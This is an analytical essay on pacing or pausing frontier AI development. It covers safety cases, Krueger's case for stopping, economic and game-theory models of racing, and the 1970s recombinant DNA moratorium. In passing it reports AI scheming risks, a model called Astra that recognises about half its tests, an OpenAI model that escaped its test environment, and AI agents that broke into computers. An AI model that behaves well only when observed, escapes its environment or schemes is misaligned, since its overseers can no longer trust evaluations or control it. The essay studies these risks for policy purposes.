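A rule that lets developers proceed only if a system is safe needs a way to judge whether it is. The leading candidate is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aviation and other industries also use it. Buhl and colleagues think it could serve both companies and regulators, though more work is needed before safety cases can do much to inform decisions.

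The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a detailed attack on using safety cases to pace development, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Under the system it criticizes, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

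Westover supposes that auditors have a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks this would still be a poor way to set the pace of development. A company's model could pass the test, and thieves could then steal the company's methods and build something dangerous with them. The test would also fail a model only when danger was close. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and a sudden stop would leave little time for international talks.

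Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". He also lists the opposite risk, that the system could pause development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

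In an older post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20% chance of keeping the total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% to his standard of assurance if they built AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. Much of the risk comes from scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even if all the evidence looked favourable and lowered the chance of scheming to 3%, which Greenblatt considers optimistic, a company would still have to cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 12.

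Google DeepMind, for example, has published a safety case claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argues that causing such harm would take both the stealth of a top human expert and a good grasp of the model's own situation, and that the model fell short in tests. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), six people examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. They found no definition of "severe harm" and no clear account of whether "the model" included the tools it could use. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Two software accidents did major damage without any: in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight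 Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Barrett and colleagues see this as a reason for more outside review, and they want other companies to publish safety cases as DeepMind did. Their findings support publication, since a vague assurance that the model was safe would have given them much less to criticize. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document in any decision about releasing the model.

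Safety engineers blame some of these faults on the way AI companies have borrowed the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and that crash-free tests are only part of the argument. AI companies mostly write safety cases after training, and argue that testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to begin before development and continue until a system is retired, so that they cover decisions such as how to train a model. This partly answers the cliff analogy, because a company would have to defend its choices long before release, but it does not supply the missing science.

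Ron Bodkin, in a comment on David Manheim's *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, argues that compulsory safety cases would give companies a reason to pay for that science. He would require stricter cases as models gained riskier abilities, and eventually require them for training as well as release. If nobody can yet make a convincing case for a dangerous model, auditors should refuse to approve it. The requirement would then work as a moratorium on dangerous models. Westover's main doubt is whether auditors would keep refusing when billions of dollars depended on their decision, and better tests would only partly resolve it.

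Westover would rather start with limits that don't require judging a particular model, such as a six-month delay before companies may use new models for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most explosive phase of self-improvement by a year. An auditor can check a percentage more easily than an argument about a model's hidden goals, but a cap treats careful and careless research alike. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepted that a risk-based system would be ideal if a government ran it well, since companies would gain by choosing safer methods. But it warned that subjective judgements leave more room for incompetence or malice.

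### What a regulator has to see

Even a good test achieves little if failing it has no consequences. Rodriguez reports that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Greenblatt worried that some researchers were building tests that would not change anyone's actions even if the results were bad, and he did not expect any company to stop voluntarily because it lacked a safety case.

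Krueger takes this further in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*. He begins by asking why anyone would require safety tests unless they were prepared to stop building systems that failed. His main claim is that stopping AI is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than other kinds of regulation. He uses "stopping" to mean a treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, and he sets aside the difficulty of getting politicians to agree.

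He then imagines an agreement between the United States and China that lets some AI work continue. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and what they were being used for, while factories kept making more. A list of permitted uses might allow existing models and forbid new training, but people can make AI more powerful without training, for instance by using current models to design better tools. They might also split a forbidden job into innocent-looking pieces.

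If the list could change, the two countries would need shared standards for what to add. Krueger says no set of tests can show that a system will not go rogue, and each side could design its models to pass. Finally, a country that broke the agreement would already have its chips and models. It might need months to train a new model, but only days to adapt an existing one. If the chips and factories were gone, he thinks other countries would probably have years to respond while it rebuilt them.

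Much of the advantage he describes comes from removing the chips. A ban on training that leaves the data centres running has many of the same problems as conditional permission.

| Task for the regulator | Chips and factories dismantled | New training banned, data centres still running | Development allowed on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hardware | Look for hidden chips and secret factories | Track a large and possibly growing stock | Track a large and growing stock |
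| Check how people use it | Little to check, since any large cluster is a breach | Tell training and capability research from ordinary use | Tell approved research from unapproved research |
| Judge whether models are safe | Only when somebody proposes to restart | Mainly when somebody proposes to restart | For each new frontier model |
| Respond to a breach | Probably years | Days to months | Days to months |

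Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every scheme short of switching off the chips needs auditors to verify how companies use their compute, because a company that cheats can always do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

Krueger is right that a full ban spares the regulator from judging each model. But if the ban is meant to end, somebody must still decide when AI has become safe enough to resume development. Dismantling the chips would also take away the current services that Rodriguez expects people to keep under a milder halt. Setting politics aside leaves out much of the difficulty, because one can reasonably think a ban would be easier to enforce but much harder to agree on. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger responds that people who call such measures too extreme are reasoning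 as if the danger were not real.

Manheim largely agrees with Krueger about the danger but thinks stopping and regulating don't need to be treated as rival options. National law is suited to fraud, discrimination and liability, and treaties are suited to races that no country can end alone. Krueger has since clarified that he does not oppose regulation. He thinks an international stop would let countries regulate as they wished without worrying about falling behind.

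### Errors that nobody can correct

Most safety rules come from experience. A product fails, investigators find out why, and the rules improve. This works if the first serious failure leaves people able to learn from it. They might not be able to if an AI system spread copies of itself, or if a stolen model helped somebody build a weapon. Collingridge's approach assumes that people can recover from some mistakes, so it offers little reassurance when the first large mistake with a technology might be irreversible.

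Critics reply that smaller failures come first. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on its two writers' long experience of predictions of environmental doom. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than those who predict catastrophe think. The essay does not deny that AI agents can do terrible damage, but it finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. One reader similarly replied to Krueger that unsafe AI is emerging gradually, through steady gains that people can see.

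The Hugging Face attack supports the critics on the order of events, since a serious but limited failure came before any catastrophe. Such warnings are enough only if people notice them and act in time. Astra's ability to recognise about half its tests makes noticing harder, because a model that behaves well only under observation produces fewer warnings. Action can also be slow, as Wiblin was still counting votes for a strong US law months after the attack. The critics' argument fits cyberattacks and other harms that grow with use better than it fits a sudden loss of control, where the disaster might come just one model after the warning.

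### Who writes the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, accuses Amodei of inviting regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaints that the plan doesn't address how to control the officials who would hold the power to stop AI, and that regulating frontier companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation brings accusations of capture.

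Regulators can be captured without bribery if they depend on a few experts. Collingridge worried about fields that a few experts dominate, and Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. AI regulators will likewise depend on people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies that build them.

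Companies can also try to avoid binding rules by publishing ethical principles and then arguing that a law would be redundant. Such principles are easy to revise. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Even when the law imposes a duty, companies may comply only on paper. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate safety policy, and he takes this as evidence that companies will submit one document for the law and have another "for real".

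A halt would also be open to lobbying. A ban on training stronger models would freeze the ranking of companies on the day it began, so the leaders could go on selling the best models while nobody was allowed to catch up. They would have good reason to lobby for a limit just above their own latest model. A percentage cap on research compute would also favour the leaders, since 15% of a large company's computers is far more than 15% of a newcomer's. A simple ban does give lobbyists fewer decisions to influence, at least until officials start granting exemptions for defence or medicine.

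### The burden of proof

Supporters and opponents of a pause partly agree on giving government the power to stop AI development. Amodei rejects a pause, but his proposed law would let the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials could also block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, who wants AI research paused as soon as possible, supports giving government this power. He expects bitter arguments over its use but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

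Fist and Khan would hold the power to stop development in reserve, whereas Westover thinks the evidence already justifies a slowdown and that waiting for a mature science of risk would waste the time available.

They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible lets development continue until the evidence goes against it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence puts the burden on developers. Krueger applied the same principle to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. He argued that "the onus should be on" the company to show with very high confidence that the model had not copied itself elsewhere, even if it probably had not.

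Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was with Astra. Because the testers were uncertain, OpenAI could have released the model if officials had needed to prove it dangerous before blocking it, but not if OpenAI had needed to prove it safe first.

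## What economic and game-theory models show

When evidence of a danger is unclear, how much caution is justified depends partly on how quickly people would learn of the danger and what their rivals would do in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have studied these questions with mathematical models in which imaginary planners, companies or countries choose what best serves their aims. The models can show what a person has to believe for halting, or racing ahead, to be the sensible choice, but they contain too little data about AI to settle whether a halt would be wise.

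### Waiting for news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask whether slowing the spread of a promising technology ever makes economic sense. They imagine a planner who decides when each sector switches from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the harm begins at a random date, grows with the technology's power, and continues in some sectors because they can't switch back.

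In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. This probability falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it were coming. In their example, μ starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and λ is 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would be about 8%, and after 40 years about 3%. The planner switches a sector to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so sectors where the harm would be small go first.

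If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the switch takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays the full switch partly because a fast-improving technology does more damage if it proves harmful and nobody can remove it, and partly because most of its benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. This effect appears in the dangerous sectors. With the same inputs, the safest sector would switch after about 9 years under fast growth and about 18 under slow growth. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth always favours faster adoption.

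Private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector without correcting the order. Keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can do better.

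The case for adopting the technology slowly depends on the planner learning just as fast when few sectors use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn more from early use, which would favour experiments. In their model, the planner also cannot control research, and the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. Their result is a reason to keep AI out of, say, power grids for some years while companies continue developing it, but it has no bearing on whether those companies should stop training.

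### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models two ways to learn about a technology. People learn by doing, when a company scales the technology up and sees what happens, and by waiting, as side effects emerge over time. In the model, scaling up is risky because the company cannot scale back down, and waiting delays the benefits.

In this model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than it does. The company is too eager to develop AI, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can use any mix of taxes and limits but does not know what the company will learn, or when, so it wants the rule with the best worst-case result.

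Under that simple rule, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and forbids the company from exceeding it. The company pays nothing while it stays below the limit. The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns.

The idea behind the proof is fairly intuitive. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can beat the regulator's own preferred path, so no rule can guarantee more than that path delivers. The speed limit achieves that result because an eager company will go as fast as the limit allows. If the company does have private information, it can use it only to go slower than the limit. A company more eager than society to move ahead will slow down only for reasons that would make society want to slow down too, so its private information can't make things worse. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among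 rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows why a tax alone can fail when companies learn only by doing. The worst case is a company that becomes just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. This can easily happen with rare, extreme harms, since every month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident. Under a simple tax on research, society's expected losses can then grow without limit, whereas a hard cap contains them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) find that taxes have another weakness, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each believes. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and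 a restricted trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

The theorem favours neither pacing nor a pause. The regulator's preferred path can be flat for years, and the speed limit would then be a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to hold a company to a path once the regulator has chosen one. They assume that the regulator can measure the technology's level and impose a penalty so large that nobody breaks the limit, which leaves out the enforcement problems that Krueger describes.

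### The cost of delay to people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease eventually will. The decision-maker in his models acts on behalf of everyone now alive and counts only the years those people have yet to live.

In the simplest case the choice is to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. If people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching raises life expectancy when

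(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The figure of 40 years is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or a little over 1,400. Neither figure needs to be exact, since the cut-off would still be 96% with 50 years in place of 40 and 1,250 in place of 1,400.

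Other assumptions affect the cut-off far more. If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and people could expect only 60 years of life after a successful launch, the cut-off would drop from 97% to 33%. Bostrom's later models often discount future years by 3% annually, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. Applying that rate to the simple case would lower the cut-off to about 44%, since most of the extra 1,360 years would count for almost nothing.

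Because people can delay launching AI without giving it up, Bostrom models a risk that falls over time as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate to slow pace. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting barely helps if it is very slow. For most combinations of initial risk and research progress, the best delay is a few years at most, though he finds that people should never launch AI if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

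One assumption biases these results towards launching early. Bostrom gives everybody the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch. This gives the right average lifespan, but it exaggerates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. The 170,000 deaths a day that he also cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. If launching today carries a 20% risk, the 1-in-40 rate makes a year's wait worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to about 18%. At the lower death rate, a cut to 19.4% would be enough.

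Bostrom's most detailed model divides the wait into two phases, before and after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence. In the first phase, safety research makes moderate progress. In the second, researchers can study the system itself, and the risk falls quickly for some months before progress slows again. The best plan is then usually to pause for between a few months and a few years after building the system and before deploying it widely. In many scenarios it is also best to build the system sooner than companies would by default. This plan resembles the surgical pause that Alexander described, and it depends on rapid safety progress once the system exists, which Bostrom assumes. If Christiano is right that security and governance need years of preparation, much of the useful waiting has to happen before the system is built.

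Bostrom then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best launch date now depends on the results, so the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would lengthen the delay.

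In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled that some of Bostrom's calculations favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, though many of them care about future generations. Bostrom is open about this restriction and leaves the wider question to later work. The restriction matters a great deal, because Bostrom notes that his 2003 research found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

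Häggström also doubts that people want to maximise their expected years of life. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for caution by making each extra year worth less than the one before, and he observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But his adjustment is mild. On the standard formula, someone with the degree of caution he uses would refuse the coin flip but accept a chance of immediate death just under 40% for the same prize, a bet that few people would take.

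Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. This objection concerns who may decide, so a better estimate of life expectancy could not answer it.

### Racing against rivals

Bostrom's decision-maker has no competitors, but an earlier paper he co-wrote, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, where μ measures how much skill matters, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures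 enmity.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

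With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams at half the maximum enmity, it falls to zero. Surprisingly, if two teams at maximum enmity know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a close competitor has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Responding to Amodei's call for pacing, they ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle.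 If it goes beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap between that company and safety knowledge widens.

A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single disaster rate, *h*, and find three cases:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays better than pacing even for the two companies together, and lasting cooperation is impossible.
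- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Both companies would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down if the other will race regardless.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Racing is no longer stable, but pacing is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing then sacrifices little growth. In the middle case, companies can sustain pacing with the threat that if either breaks away, both will race forever.

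The threat works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new systems internal before deploying them. A longer lag lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and in the middle case pacing can collapse once the lag is too long. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. When companies can respond to each other, openness makes restraint possible. This finding supports Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside each company, since they could report on systems that the public has not seen.

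The companies hold back only because they fear for their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everybody else, pacing would be easier to sustain. If executives privately believed the risk was below the lower boundary, they would race regardless of the true risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the danger and agree on it, but Altman and Zuckerberg plainly don't agree.

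### When both sides would rather stop

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's victory at full enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two countries each choose to race for superintelligence or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. If the winner loses control of the system, both countries lose C. The probability of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

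Suppose the countries are equally capable and fairly sure how hard superintelligence is to build. A country that races against a pausing rival then wins about 82% of the time under Roussel and colleagues' formula. If C = 1, meaning a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first in each cell.

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
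| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and receive 0.28, though each would have received 0.50 if both had paused. Critics of a moratorium usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind. The next case assumes that a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe victory is good.

| C = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
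| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

If B pauses, A now does best by pausing too. If B races, A still prefers to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 18% to 50% while the chance of catastrophe rises only from 12% to 15%. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and both countries prefer the pause. Each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these inputs, both outcomes are stable when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races.

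Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is well ahead, it may pause out of fear of catastrophe while the trailing country races because it sees a chance to catch up. American opponents of a halt expect similar behavior from China.

The boundaries depend on the inputs. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe rather than 15%, mutual pausing would be stable only if C exceeded about 2.9. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize, the boundary would fall to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on expert surveys, whose answers vary widely.

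The result depends more on a less visible assumption, that mutual pausing is worth 0.50 because it gives each country an even chance of winning superintelligence safely. A pause in this game therefore causes no delay, always makes the technology safe, and still leaves one of the two countries with superintelligence. A government that expected a moratorium to last for decades, or shared Bostrom's worries about people dying in the meantime, would value a pause less. The countries also choose only once and cannot check on each other, though a real agreement would depend on repeated choices and verification.

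Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' perception of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium. Their evidence shows growing concern, but the Trump administration's response to the calls for pacing in September 2026 suggests that public concern does not necessarily change how a government weighs catastrophe against victory.

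### Numbers that go in as assumptions

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that has decided to use more compute for safety research and must take it either from customers or from research into stronger systems. In his main scenario, taking the compute from customers and using most of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Despite their precision, these percentages are results from a mathematical model, not a forecast.

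The 75% is an input that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as the risk if development goes ahead at full speed. To set how much protection safety research provides, he assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. That number also comes from the AI Futures Project, but as its judgement of the risk under a system of safety cases. Gan describes reading it as a 12-month pause as "a modeling choice". His paper assumes that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

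The scenario's results depend heavily on those two percentages. Gan adds up the danger over time into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% means H = 1.39, and 40% means H = 0.51, so the assumed pause removes about 63% of the danger. To match that reduction, safety research at the company's ordinary level of effort has to halve the danger roughly every eight months. If the assumed risk after the pause were 65% instead of 40%, each halving would take more than two years, and every safety measure in the scenario would look much weaker.

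Gan acknowledges this and repeats the exercise with a starting risk of 25%, which his plan cuts to 14%. The absolute numbers change greatly, but the plan removes about half of the risk each time. His answer about who should give up compute stays the same. If finishing development would soon leave customers with more than about 64% of the company's compute, it should come from them, because they would then lose a lot from any delay. Otherwise, some should also come from research into stronger systems. That conclusion is more useful than the 51% because it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

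The productivity of safety research matters more when a regulator makes promises. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. Without any safety research, the final system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the risk must be halved nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, a company that put all its compute into safety would need about 17 months to do this. It has 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises, however the company divides its compute. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator that made both promises might have to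 break one.

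## Genetic research, where pauses led to rules

Nobody has measured how much a year's pause in AI development would improve safety, but biologists have halted parts of their own research several times. The best-known halt began in 1974 and concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The Future of Life Institute cited it as a precedent for its 2023 letter. In 2017, the institute had drawn up a set of AI principles at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met to discuss recombinant DNA.

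### An experiment that one laboratory dropped

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that he urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Mertz later helped find a much easier way to join DNA from two sources. She used it to combine virus and bacterial DNA, then destroyed the product rather than put it into living cells.

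Other scientists went ahead with different DNA. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA carrying resistance to two antibiotics, and that bacteria had copied the result. The younger scientists there were uneasy, and the conference's two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy gave the job to a committee led by Berg.

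In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment voluntarily:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings called plasmids that bacteria carry.

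For a third type, joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the eleven signatories asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. All other work could continue. They set no end date for the pause, but they called for an international meeting early the next year and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They had less evidence of danger than people who want to slow AI today, because no recombinant organism had hurt anybody, whereas AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers.

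Many scientists disliked the request, but every laboratory complied, as Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled.

### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The scientists agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The rules would start strict and change as people learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments roughly as follows.

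| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
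| High | Work that could create a severe danger to health or ecosystems | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products | None judged sufficient |

The scheme included the use of bacteria meant to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an accidental escape would do little harm. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the strains scientists then developed were tougher than the scientists believed.

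The scientists also had selfish reasons to agree. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what they might owe if their experiments injured somebody. Many expected politicians to write the rules if scientists did not. Even so, Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against the final document.

### From a promise to a condition of funding

It took another sixteen months to turn the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, issued them on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than the conference's recommendations, as NIH (1976) noted. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether. They also prohibited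 the deliberate release of modified organisms, which was a particular concern for NIH.

The NIH guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon imposed them on the researchers they funded. Because the guidelines were not laws, companies remained free to ignore them, though most chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements. Critics in several towns were threatening to seek local bans. He therefore published the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that federal law required. The voluntary agreements had lasted long enough for officials to write rules, but apparently only barely.

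On the day the guidelines came out, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed city hall for a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new genetics laboratory. Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The city later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

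Meanwhile a panel of residents with no experience in biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company, heard both sides. They met twice a week for four months and agreed unanimously that the work should continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions, according to Cambridge Day. For instance, the city required that laboratory technicians sit on the committees overseeing the research and that workers receive safety training. The National Library of Medicine describes both rules as going beyond the NIH's. In February 1977 the council adopted the plan unanimously. Even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

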